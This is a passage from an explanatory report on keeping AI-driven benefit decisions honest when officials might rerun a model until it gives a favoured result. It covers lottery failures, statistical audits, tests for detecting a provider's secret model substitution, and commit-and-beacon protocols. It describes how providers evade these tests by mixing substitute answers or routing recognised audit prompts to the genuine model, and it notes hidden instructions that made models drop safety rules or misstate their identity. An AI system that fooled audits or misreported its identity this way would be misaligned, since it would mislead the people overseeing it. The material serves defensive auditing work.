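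Tipton only had to know the winning numbers before buying a ticket, not choose them. An official who can predict an agency's seeds could similarly help a friend by telling them which day to apply.

Courts that assign judges by computer have a similar weakness if an insider can influence the assignment. The Prosecutor's Office of Bulgaria (2020) announced an investigation after an audit found vulnerabilities in the country's central case-assignment system that could allow unauthorised manipulation. Separately, the Sofia City Court did not submit the record of its first selection of a judge for a bank's insolvency case. The court blamed its internet connection, but an official check found no evidence for this, the news agency BTA reported in *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*. Neither report establishes that anyone repeated an assignment until a preferred judge came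 up.

### The 2012 visa lottery

Random draws can also go wrong when nobody is trying to influence them. The US diversity visa lottery offers 50,000 visas a year to people from countries with few recent immigrants to the United States. The State Department received almost 15 million petitions for the 2012 lottery. It was supposed to number them, shuffle them by computer within each region and select from the top of each list.

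In *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how a new program meant to shuffle the petitions instead took them in the order the computer had stored them. As a result, 98 percent of the winners had applied on the first two days of a thirty-day period. The other 2 percent won because the database had filled gaps in its storage with later petitions.

The program had passed its tests. The State Department's Office of Inspector General, in *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), found that the testers had checked only for the right limit in each region and the right total number of winners. An unshuffled list meets both conditions. The department had successfully used a commercial statistics program for years before switching to this one.

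The department learned of the problem from complaints, after about 22,000 winners had seen their results. It voided the lottery and held another, which did not select most of the people who sued. They had argued that the first result was still random because no applicant had known which dates the program would favour. The trial judge said this argument would "make a hash of the statute and defy common sense", Courthouse News reported. The law required the department to put the petitions in random order, so it was not enough that applicants didn't know the favoured dates.

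The department reran a random decision after seeing who had won, which is also what a dishonest operator does. But it did so publicly, for all applicants, and because of a program defect that had nothing to do with who the winners were. The appeals court reviewed sworn evidence of the defect, found the rerun reasonable, and called the department's software practices negligent at most.

Even a correct draw in this lottery was hard to defend. Kroll and colleagues explain that nobody could reproduce a result later because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system. Some applicants suspected that the US government picked its favourites. Winners could face reprisals from people who saw a visa as proof of secret collaboration with the United States.

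### The 1969 draft lottery

On December 1, 1969, during the Vietnam War, the United States held a lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men. Officials placed the 366 possible birthdays in capsules and drew them one by one. Men born on the first date drawn would be called first.

Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, and Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, trace the bias to how officials loaded and mixed the capsules. They put the January capsules in a box, added February's and pushed the two groups together, then did the same with each later month, so January's capsules were mixed eleven times and December's only once. Officials then shook the box, carried it up and down three flights of stairs and poured the capsules into a bowl without stirring them. The people drawing the capsules mostly took them from the top.

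Birthdays late in the year were drawn too early. The average draft number should have been about 183.5 in every month, but The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported within weeks that it ranged from 225.8 for March down to 121.5 for December. Of the 183 dates that the military would call first, 109 were from the second half of the year and 74 were from the first. Starr calculates that a fair draw would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 2,000 times.

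Statisticians could find this bias because the lottery published all 366 results. The refused applicant has only one.

Officials also had a warning from the 1940 draft lottery. They had poured numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses called too short. According to Fienberg, none of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. After the criticism of the 1969 lottery, officials used a more complicated procedure for the next one, and Starr found no significant sign of bias in its results.

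## Can manipulation be detected from the outputs alone?

An auditor who has only the finished decisions can sometimes detect manipulation across many files, but almost never in a single one. The auditor compares the agency's approval rate with the rate expected from honest draws, which requires access to the model that made the decisions. This works best when the auditor already suspects that decisions about a particular group of applicants were manipulated.

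### A single decision

Even in an honest draw, a very strong file with p = 0.99 is refused one time in 100. A refusal alone therefore does not show that anyone cheated, just as a single tails would not with the coin described earlier, which lands heads 99 times in 100.

A single outcome can provide only limited evidence of manipulation. If an honest draw produces an outcome with probability q, an official who guarantees that outcome makes it only 1/q times as likely, so seeing it multiplies the odds of manipulation by at most 1/q. That factor is 1.4 for a refusal of the benefits file (p = 0.30), 3.3 for an approval of it, and 100 for a refusal of the very strong file. If officials steer one strong file in 10,000 towards refusal, a refusal raises the odds of manipulation to only about 1 in 100.

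The exception is an outcome that the declared sampling process cannot produce. In the customer-support example, a top-p threshold of 0.9 removed the option of denying the request. If the operator declared that setting and the system still denied a request, the operator must have used a different setting, model or input. The denial would not be evidence of selective rerunning, which only returns answers that the model can give. An auditor also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible by rerunning the model. If 300 reruns produce no denial, the true denial rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

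### Counting approvals across many files

With many files, the auditor can add up small discrepancies. The auditor takes a set of decided files and runs the agency's model m times on each, with the recorded input and settings. The share of approvals on file i is an estimate of its approval probability, pᵢ. Let yᵢ be 1 if the agency approved the file and 0 if it refused. The test statistic is

Z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / √Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

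The numerator is the number of approvals beyond what honest draws would produce on average. The denominator is the standard deviation of that surplus, a measure of how much it varies by chance. A single honest draw on file i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the variances of independent draws add. If every decision comes from one honest draw, Z will be between −2 and 2 about 95 percent of the time and above 3 only about once in 740 audits.

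This formula treats each pᵢ as known. An estimate from m reruns has its own variance, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m, so the auditor multiplies the sum under the square root by (1 + 1/m). This raises the standard deviation by about 5 percent with ten reruns per file and about 0.5 percent with 100. If m is small, the auditor should also multiply each estimated pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) by m/(m − 1), because the raw estimate is too low on average.

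Suppose the agency decides 200 files, each with an approval probability of p = 0.30. Honest draws would approve 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Suppose an official then gives 20 favoured applicants up to five draws each and stops at the first approval. Each of them has an 83 percent chance of approval instead of 30 percent, which raises the expected total by about 10.6 approvals.

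| Files tested | Expected approvals | Standard deviation | Average surplus | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 60 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| The favoured 20 | 6 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 5.2 |

Across all 200 files, honest sampling would produce a surplus this large about one time in 20, so an auditor could not reasonably accuse anyone. The agency would approve about 17 of the 20 favoured files, and honest sampling would produce 17 or more approvals among them only about once in 1.8 million times. The surplus is harder to detect across all 200 files because the 180 files decided honestly add random variation without adding to the surplus.

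Z can also miss steering in opposite directions. If the official instead gives ten friends up to five draws to get an approval and ten enemies up to five draws to get a refusal, the friends gain about 5.3 approvals and the enemies lose about 3.0. These partly cancel, leaving a net surplus of 0.4 standard deviations.

Files with a very low approval probability need an exact calculation, because Z relies on an approximation that works poorly when approvals are rare. Even a few approvals among such files can suggest manipulation. For example, if 20 files each have p = 0.01, honest draws would produce three or more approvals only about once in 1,000 times.

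Even a very large Z shows only that single draws from this model do not explain the decisions. The auditor still has to find out who caused the discrepancy and why. Caseworkers may have overruled the model for good reasons, or the provider may have replaced it.

### Choosing the group before looking

The auditor in the example found the surplus by testing the right 20 people. If the auditor hadn't known who they were, finding a suspicious group in the results would not have shown manipulation. An honest agency would also have approved about 60 of the 200 files, so anyone could pick 20 approved applicants and report that all of them succeeded. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 files from 200, so some groups will always look suspicious, even when the agency is honest.

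The auditor therefore has to define the group by something other than its outcomes. The group could be the files one official handled, the applicants who share an address with a staff member, or the people who phoned to complain. The names could also come from a colleague's tip.

Testing several groups creates a milder version of the same problem. Suppose ten officials each handled 20 files, and the auditor tests each official separately with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If all ten are honest, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.5 percent for each official. The surplus among the favoured 20 is large enough to remain significant even if the auditor had tested 90,000 groups. But if only five of one official's 20 files had received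 extra draws, the surplus would be about 1.3 standard deviations, too small to pass even the uncorrected threshold.

Complaints also don't reliably identify the right group. Kroll and colleagues point out that if people audit only their own decisions, nobody who benefited from a departure from the rules will report it. They add that even experts who review many decisions together may miss overt special treatment of certain people.

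### Testing while decisions arrive

An auditor may want to check decisions as the agency makes them and stop once the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, this repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. Testing the accumulated decisions ten times, each time at a 5 percent threshold, raises the overall risk of a false alarm to about 19 percent. If there is no limit on the number of tests, an honest agency is certain to fail eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues warn in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

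Sequential tests based on e-values avoid this. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) explains it as a bet. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets all of it on each new result, at odds that would be fair if the agency were honest. The auditor's wealth is the e-value. By Ville's inequality, if the agency is honest, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm can therefore check after every decision and raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

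Suppose the auditor suspects that certain applicants get up to five draws each, which would raise their approval probability from 0.30 to 0.83. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 0.83/0.30, about 2.8, after each approval and by 0.17/0.70, about 0.24, after each refusal. With honest draws, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Three approvals in a row raise the wealth to about 21, enough for an alarm with a false-alarm risk of 5 percent. Lowering that risk to one in 1,000 would require seven in a row.

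If the suspicion is right, the auditor needs five or six files on average to reach 20. Without knowing the group, the auditor could only bet that the agency's overall approval rate has risen from 30 to about 35 percent, and would need roughly 460 files.

The auditor may also switch to a different group at any time, as long as each bet comes before the result. An auditor who becomes suspicious while reviewing January's decisions can therefore run a valid test of that suspicion on February's. Zhou and colleagues use this approach to search for kinds of input on which an AI system performs below a required standard, and sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. They also prove that passing such an audit does not show that the system meets the standard throughout unless the auditor's search would eventually find any failure that exists, so an auditor who checks a few groups and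 finds nothing has learned little about the others.

### Is the service running the promised model?

The Z test assumes that the auditor reruns the same model that made the decisions. Suppose the provider had quietly switched to a model that approves each of the 200 files with probability 0.40. The agency would approve about 80 of them, 3.1 standard deviations more than the auditor expects, even if it drew only once per file.

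Researchers have developed tests for such a switch that use only the text a service returns. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), starts from a score for each pair of answers: the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then computes

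MMD = average score within the service's answers + average score within the trusted answers − 2 × average score between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the measure should be close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, the auditor recomputes it many times, either after shuffling the answers between the two sets or on new pairs of sets drawn from the trusted copy.

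In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the rate at which it detected an altered model) of 77.4 percent. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's version of one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The researchers accepted either of two common numerical precisions as legitimate and used a Bonferroni correction when they tested several sets of prompts. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

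The Rank-based Uniformity Test, or RUT, asks the service each question only once. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe these steps:

1. Send an ordinary user's prompt to the service and keep its one answer.
2. Draw 100 answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy.
3. Score all 101 answers by how far down the trusted model's list of likely tokens their tokens tend to be.
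4. Record where the service's answer ranks among the 100 others, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat with other prompts and test whether the fractions are spread evenly.

If the service runs the right model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A different model's answers will land too often in some parts of the ranking. Because the prompts look like normal traffic and none repeats, a dishonest provider has trouble recognising the audit.

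Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per audit and averaged each test's power over shares of substituted answers ranging from none to all. A perfect test would score close to 1. Against models quantized to 4 bits per weight, RUT scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and MMD between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models. RUT did much better when the model had a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90.

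One of their commercial tests shows that a harmless difference can cause an alarm. MMD flagged one provider's version of the model Mistral every time, while RUT rarely did. The provider's software had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, MMD's alarm rate fell from 100 to 21 percent.

Both tests need a trusted source of answers for comparison, and RUT also needs the model's internal probabilities. In practice, an outside auditor can use RUT only on models whose weights are public. MMD can compare a closed service with samples saved earlier, which at least shows whether the service has changed.

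### How a provider can evade these tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several ways of detecting a substituted model and tried to defeat them. In other research, text classifiers told different models apart about 98 percent of the time. In this study, when one model was a quantized version of the other, they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model to identify itself also failed. Its answers could reveal its family but not its size or precision, and a hidden instruction often made it give a false identity.

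A provider can also mix answers from the original model and a substitute. When a quantized substitute produced only 20 percent of the answers, the MMD test did no better than chance. On smaller models, the test had less than 20 percent power even without mixing, far below the median power that Gao and colleagues reported across a wider range of alterations.

Third, the provider can recognise the audit by comparing incoming prompts with known benchmark questions. It then sends any matches to the genuine model and the rest to the cheaper one. It can also stop revealing token probabilities, which allow stronger tests than text alone. RUT's ordinary prompts make the audit harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider who knows the method and uses the genuine model for the prompts most likely to expose the substitute.

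More recent methods handle mixing better. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that honest providers also differ from one another, for example in their temperatures, cut-offs and default instructions. In its tests, with alarm thresholds high enough to allow for these differences, adapted versions of MMD and RUT never detected a service that replaced 10 percent of its answers, given 200 requests.

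Their own method measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising, since a substitute model produces more of them. With 200 requests, it detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. On each of 26 ordinary, apparently honest endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of audits.

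But the method hardly ever detected one version of the claimed model's previous release in long answers, even when it supplied a quarter of them. The results also depended on which settings the auditor considered legitimate. When the researchers left out those that penalise repeated words, the method wrongly flagged the model's own developer in 27 percent of audits.

Other methods rely on specially chosen questions. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings, because each model favors different outputs when asked for random ones. They detected a 30 percent substitution with an average power of 85 percent, for pairs of models that preliminary tests had shown to be distinguishable. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. In simulations, it detected substitution 95 percent of the time when the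 substitute answered as few as 15 percent of requests.

Substitution happens in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84 percent of the time through Google's official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers caution that a match with another model's fingerprint suggests substitution but does not prove it. An endpoint may also switch models over time, so passing a check today does not establish which model was used to decide a file last month.

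### Why model tests do not reveal rerunning

A model test that sends fresh questions to the provider will pass even if the agency reruns files, because the agency chooses among the outputs after the provider returns them.

Applying such a test to the agency's stored decisions does not help much either, because an approval the agency kept after discarding refusals reads like any other. If the auditor knows the approval probabilities, no analysis of the answers' text can therefore add evidence of this kind of rerunning beyond what the decisions provide, and the Z test already uses those.

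Karvonen and colleagues similarly argue that tests comparing distributions leave room for manipulation, because many different outputs are consistent with the same model. They say a check using a shared seed would remove most of that room.

### How many files an audit needs

If the auditor does not know which files to suspect, the number of files needed rises steeply as manipulation becomes rarer. Suppose every file has an approval probability of p = 0.30, and an official gives some files up to five draws to get an approval. The table shows how many files the auditor must examine for the average surplus of approvals to reach three standard deviations, assuming the auditor knows each approval probability exactly.

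| Share of files steered | Files needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 670 |
| 5% | about 2,700 |
| 1% | about 67,000 |
| 0.1% | about 6.7 million |

Halving the share of steered files quadruples the number of files needed to detect the steering. A substitute model can be easier to detect, because its individual answers may look unusual. Zhang, Zhang and Qin calculate that, when their method has enough such answers, halving the substitute's share only about doubles the number of queries needed.

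Reruns also take computation. Ten reruns on each of 67,000 files would take 670,000 draws, and each draw would include a long passage of reasoning if the model writes one. An auditor who suspects a particular group of 20 files could run each of them 100 times with only 2,000 draws.

Examining more files does not help the auditor tell steering from model error if the auditor's copy of the model differs slightly from the agency's. In the example, steering 1 percent of the files raises the overall approval rate by about half a percentage point. If the auditor's copy underestimates the approval probabilities by the same amount, because of different rounding or an undocumented setting, an honest agency will show the same surplus of approvals. Comparing groups of similar files within the agency can help, since an error in the copy should affect them about equally, but the auditor again has to know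 which groups to compare.

If the provider has retired the model, the auditor cannot estimate the approval probabilities. The auditor could still compare the approval rates of similar applicants, but would have to show that their files were equally strong.

An official who manipulates only a few files can escape all of these tests. Suppose he reruns the model until it approves one friend a year, and each friend's file has an approval probability of p = 0.30. Even if the auditor knows exactly which file to examine and has a perfect copy of the model, the approval is only 1.5 standard deviations above expectation, and three in ten such files would have been approved without reruns.

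## How can the random numbers be put beyond anyone's choice?

An operator can give up its choice of random numbers by settling everything else about a decision before the seed exists, then taking the seed from a value that nobody involved controls. The order of these steps provides the evidence of honesty. Several methods can produce such a value, and the more elaborate ones close gaps that the simpler ones leave.

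### A sealed number at the airport

Edward Felten, a co-author of Kroll and colleagues, worked through the example of random airport searches in a 2012 blog post, *Accountable Algorithms: An Example*. Travellers must not know in advance whom the checkpoint will search, but each of them should be able to check afterwards that the choice was honest. The procedure takes a day:

1. Before the checkpoint opens, the authority picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it.
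2. Officials roll dice in public to get a second number, Q.
3. The authority adds the two. The sum, K = R + Q, is the key for the day.
4. Each traveller gives a name, N. A public selection function S(K, N) returns "yes" for about 5 percent of names, and officials search those travellers.
5. In the evening the authority opens the commitment. Anyone can now add R to Q and recompute the answer for their own name.

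Travellers cannot predict the result because R is secret. The authority knows R but commits to it before the dice are rolled, so it cannot choose the result by picking an R that cancels out the roll.

Readers of the post soon found a gap in using names. Someone who got through without a search could come back with a weapon, or send an accomplice who gave the same name. Felten replied that the "name" must be unique and outside the traveller's control, and that officials could search anyone who came back on the same day. Another reader objected that officials could then search anyone they liked by claiming that the person had already come through that day.

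A more serious weakness for the benefits agency is that insiders can know the key before it is used. At the checkpoint, the authority knows K all day, so an insider can work out who will be searched and warn a friend to stay at home. If the agency used one key per day, an official could test a friend's file against each morning's key and submit it on the first favourable day. With approval probability p = 0.30, that would take 3.3 days on average.

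The procedure also relies on fair dice. Kroll and colleagues note that someone could weight the dice, or chill some lottery balls in a freezer and then pick out the cold ones.

### Coin flips between people who distrust each other

Two parties can generate a random number without dice if each supplies part of the randomness. Manuel Blum, a computer scientist, showed how in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1983), which Kroll and colleagues recommend as an introduction. In a simple version, the agency commits to a bit, 0 or 1. The applicant then announces a bit, and the agency opens its commitment. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. If either side picks its bit at random, the result is random whatever the other side does. The same exchange produces a seed if the parties use long numbers instead of single bits.

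Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, a blog post on a similar problem, describes a version for any number of parties. Each party publishes a commitment to its share of the seed, and the parties reveal their shares only after all of them have committed. One random share is enough to make the seed random, as long as its owner does not leak it early. Without the commitments, the last party to publish could try different shares until it got a seed it wanted.

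Even with commitments, the last party to reveal learns the seed before anyone else and can withhold its share. Suppose it wants the benefits file approved and sees that the seed leads to a refusal. If the others start again, it gets a second draw, and the chance of approval rises from 30 to 51 percent. If they carry on without its share, it has still chosen between two seeds. Two colluding parties who reveal last can choose among four seeds, which raises the chance to 76 percent, and three can choose among eight, which raises it to 94 percent.

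Between two people, it may be enough to make whoever refuses to open lose the toss. For larger groups, Educated Guesswork suggests using a few parties with reputations to lose, such as big accounting firms.

### Lottery results

Another remedy is to take the randomness from an event unrelated to the decision. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, randomly selects ten volunteers for its nominating committee using numbers such as lottery results or the last digits of stock prices.

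Thomson (2023) proposed another version of this procedure in *A Verifiable Random Selection Process*, a draft that has since expired. A facilitator publishes the candidates' names, the lotteries that will supply the numbers, their dates, and a commitment to a secret code. After the lotteries, the facilitator reveals the code, and a published formula combines it with the results to produce a key. The formula then uses the key and each candidate's name to compute that candidate's position, and the candidates with the lowest positions win. Three or four lotteries are probably enough, since each often provides more than 20 bits of unpredictability, or over a million equally likely results.

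Each candidate's position depends only on the key and the name, so rearranging the list doesn't affect it. The benefits agency could similarly compute each file's seed from its case number, so that an official could no longer help a friend by reordering the files.

The draft's procedure is less robust when a winner drops out. To find a substitute quickly, the facilitator reveals another code and runs the formula again on the same lottery results. Only the facilitator knows in advance who the substitute will be, so a facilitator who prefers the substitute may not try hard to reach the winner. Thomson gives the example of a committee that chooses paint at random. The supplier cannot deliver enough "lavenderblush", the second run selects "aqua", and a rumor spreads that the supplier is related to the facilitator. An agency that took a new seed after every reported technical fault would invite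 the same suspicion.

Everything except the random numbers must be final before the lotteries take place. Educated Guesswork argues that this rules out even correcting mistakes afterward, because someone who spotted an error could wait for the result and report the error only if the result was unwelcome.

### Randomness beacons

Lotteries are too slow for an agency that decides cases all day. A randomness beacon publishes fresh random values around the clock. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, says that attackers must not be able to manipulate, predict or block an ideal beacon's values.

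NIST runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST signs and numbers each value and includes a hash of the previous one, so it cannot secretly change old values. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the project's home page, suggests using such values to assign court cases to judges or to select officials for financial audits. The service is still a prototype that NIST labels "beta".

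The signatures and hashes do not stop NIST from choosing a value or knowing it before publication. Kroll and colleagues report that some people distrust the beacon because NIST once standardised a random number generator in which the US National Security Agency very likely had a backdoor.

The beacon drand divides this power among the many organisations in the League of Entropy, whose founders include the internet company Cloudflare and the University of Chile. Each member holds one share of a secret signing key that nobody holds in full. In every round, more than half of the members must contribute partial signatures, which combine into a single valid signature whose hash is the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the members cannot choose the value, and anyone can check it with the group's public key. The newer of drand's two main networks, quicknet, produces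 a value every three seconds, and the older one every 30 seconds, according to drand (2023).

drand's *Security Model* explains what happens if enough members collude or lose control of their shares. They still could not change any value, but they could compute all future ones. That would be enough to cheat, because an official with access to next week's values could pick the right moment to submit a file. An attacker who disabled about half of the members might also see a value before everyone else. If too few members are online, the beacon stops.

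Software faults are another risk. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a serious fault that a League member reported in February 2025, eight months after a new release introduced it. The developers released a fix the next day. They concluded that nobody had exploited the fault on any major installation, because an attack would have been obvious. The League still maintains the beacon, with milestones listed on Karma, a grant-tracking site, through the last quarter of 2026.

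Both beacons leave open whether their numbers were unpredictable when the machines produced them. A newer one, the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), addresses this with quantum physics. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe how it works:

1. The University of Colorado publishes the settings it will use to analyse the data.
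2. NIST measures pairs of entangled photons at two stations about 110 metres apart, 15 million times in about a minute, and publishes a hash of the results.
3. The university tests whether the results contain enough unpredictability.
4. It commits to using the next drand value, and with its help distils the results into 512 evenly distributed bits.

The photon measurements are correlated in a way that would be impossible if the results had existed beforehand. This assumes that no signal travels faster than light, the stations choose their measurement settings independently of the devices, and the timing and recording equipment are reliable. People therefore still have to trust some of NIST's equipment, but they don't need a detailed model of how the photon source works.

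In its first 40 days, CURBy produced a random value in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or about 186 values a day. Most took 3.5 to 5.5 minutes. That is slow compared with drand, but one value can serve many files if the agency combines it with each case number. NIST presented CURBy as a free public service in June 2025 and suggested using it to select jury candidates.

### Verifiable random functions

If the agency computes a seed only from a beacon value and a case number, anyone else can compute it too. A neighbour who knew what was in the case file and had a copy of the model could then work out the decision. The agency can prevent this by adding a secret key, but the key must not give the agency any choice over the seed.

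A verifiable random function (VRF) meets both conditions. Micali, Rabin and Vadhan introduced the idea in 1999, and RFC 9381, a technical document from 2023, specifies several versions. The agency creates a secret key and a matching public key and computes

(output, proof) = VRF(secret key, input)

Only the holder of the secret key can compute the output, which looks random to everyone else. Anyone with the public key, the input, the output and the proof can check that the output is correct, and each input has exactly one correct output. Educated Guesswork explains, roughly, that the agency digitally signs the input, uses the signature as the proof, and hashes the signature to get the output.

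The signature method must allow only one valid signature per message. The developer 0xsoftboi points out in a blog post, *the on chain randomness landscape*, that the widely used method ECDSA doesn't meet this requirement. ECDSA uses a new random number for each signature, so the signer could produce many valid signatures for one message and keep the one whose hash suits them best.

Tax audits show why ordinary commitments are not enough. Educated Guesswork responded to reports that the US tax authority had selected two adversaries of President Trump, James Comey and Andrew McCabe, for a rare audit with odds of about one in 20,000 to 30,000. Suppose the authority hides taxpayers' names behind commitments and selects some at random. Each commitment includes a fresh secret, so two commitments to the same name look different, and the authority could enter one person hundreds of times without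 anyone noticing. A verifiable random function (VRF) always gives the same output for the same name, so duplicates would be visible.

An agency that uses a VRF can still predict the seed. An official with access to the secret key could try different case numbers until one gave a favourable seed. If the agency already knew the case when it created its keys, it could also generate new key pairs until one gave a favourable seed. The agency therefore has to publish its public key before it receives any cases, and the VRF's input has to include something the agency cannot predict, such as a future beacon value.

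### Delay functions

The last party to reveal a share has an advantage because it can learn the seed just before it has to act. A verifiable delay function removes this advantage. It is a calculation that takes a long time, say ten minutes, no matter how many computers work on it in parallel, but anyone can check the result quickly.

One common design starts with a number x and squares it over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

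x → x² → x⁴ → x⁸ → …

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers do not speed up the calculation. If the parties have one minute to reveal their shares and the seed takes ten minutes of squaring to compute, the last party must decide whether to reveal before it can know the seed. Developers of the Ethereum blockchain, which combines shares from many participants into random values, discussed this remedy on the forum Ethereum Research in 2018.

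Someone with faster hardware can compute the delay function sooner, so the delay needs a generous margin. In some versions, anyone who knows the prime factors of N can skip most of the computation. The benefits agency doesn't need a delay function if it registers each file well before the beacon value appears, because seeing the value a second early then doesn't help.

### Mixing several sources

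Because people may disagree about which source to trust, Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing several into one seed. In their simplest version, the applicant writes a short random number on the application form. The agency combines it with a random value that it committed to long before, and with an identifier that is hard to change, such as a social security number. For the greatest confidence, they would add a random value from a trusted third party.

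A hash function can combine several inputs into one seed. If one input is random and nobody could adjust the others in response to it, the seed is unpredictable even if none of the others is random. So an applicant who trusts neither the agency nor the beacon can still rely on the number on the form.

The outside value has to arrive last. Without it, an official who knows the agency's secret value could test numbers on a private copy of the model and tell a friend which one to write on the form. The form would look normal, and the agency would open its commitment faithfully.

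### A protocol for the benefits file

The agency can combine these tools into one procedure. The procedure needs an outside registry, such as a court office or an independent company, to record what the agency commits to and when.

1. **Freeze the system.** Before it accepts cases, the agency registers commitments to the model version, the instructions, the temperature and cut-offs, and the software. It also publishes its VRF public key and the exact rule for computing seeds.
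2. **Close the file.** When a case is ready, the agency registers its case number and a commitment to the complete file. The registry accepts only one commitment for each case.
3. **Wait for the beacon.** A fixed rule names the beacon round, for example the first drand round at least 60 seconds after the registry's timestamp.
4. **Compute the seed.** The agency applies the VRF to the case number and the beacon value.
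5. **Draw once.** The agency runs the model with this seed and accepts the result.
6. **Publish the evidence.** The agency registers a commitment to the output and gives the applicant the seed, the proof and the keys that open the commitments.

Suppose the agency registers the refused file at 10:00:00. The rule selects the drand round at 10:01:00, whose value nobody knows yet. When that value is published, the VRF turns it into a long number, which the program scales to u = 0.62, so the agency refuses the file. With a reasoning model, the long number would be the seed. An auditor can check the timestamps, drand's signature and the VRF proof without running the model.

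To predict the seed, someone would now need both the agency's secret key and the collusion of a majority of drand's members. Trying seeds on a private copy of the model is pointless, because the official cannot make the agency use any of them.

The rule for scaling the number also has to be part of the frozen system, and it is easy to get wrong. *A guide on how to use drand properly* (McClurg, 2023) describes a lottery that picks among seven participants by dividing one byte of a beacon value by seven and using the remainder. Because a byte's 256 possible values do not divide evenly by seven, four participants have 37 chances each and the other three have 36. The program can avoid this by discarding the few values that cause the imbalance, or by using the beacon value to seed a well-tested generator.

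### One commitment before the challenge

The protocol fails if the agency can revise its commitment after it knows the random value. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured how quickly someone can exploit this weakness in a related setting. In their system, a provider commits to the intermediate results of a model run and then proves that a random sample of the steps is correct. If the sample depends only on the provider's own commitments, a dishonest provider can fake a result, see which steps the sample covers, and keep changing the fake until the sample misses it.

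The fake made two of 25 steps false. Checking 20 steps at random would miss both false ones only once in 30 times. But with the small model GPT-2 on a laptop, each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds, so a provider that could keep trying would find a sample that missed both in less than half a second on average. If the random choice comes from outside after the provider has committed, the provider gets only one attempt.

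The 12.5 milliseconds cover only the new commitment, because the provider does not have to rerun the model. An official searching for a favourable seed usually has to rerun it for each seed. If a reasoning model took 30 seconds per run, finding an approval for the benefits file would take 100 seconds on average. When the answer is a single token, the official only needs a u below 0.30 and can find one almost instantly without rerunning the model.

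Lim and Yong conclude that an independent service must accept exactly one commitment for each request before the random challenge exists. The challenge can then be a fresh number from the auditor or the value of a beacon round named in advance. They warn that the provider can again search for random numbers it prefers if it can register many commitments and pick one later, choose among past beacon rounds, or get a new challenge by retrying under another identifier. Their software does not include the registration service, so users must supply their own.

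They also note that a timestamp on the beacon value does not show when the commitment became binding, so the registry has to record that time itself. Timestamps can be confusing even when nobody has falsified them. RaffleX (2026), a service for prize draws, published a record of a June 2026 draw in which the operator committed at 19:45:00 and revealed the result at 19:45:06. The record lists the drand round at 20:45:06, an hour after the reveal, apparently because it mixes time zones. An auditor can resolve this from the round number, because quicknet produces a new round every three seconds. drand advises users to rely on round numbers instead of clock times.

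### Ways around the protocol

If the agency learns the seed before the file is final, an official can reword the case summary, run the model privately on each version, and register the one that gives the desired answer. When the answer is a single token and u = 0.62, a new wording helps only if it raises the approval probability above 0.62. With a reasoning model, even a small change can lead to a different line of reasoning, so each wording works almost like a new draw. An official could also vary the instructions or settings in this way, so any change to them should affect only files that the agency registers afterwards.

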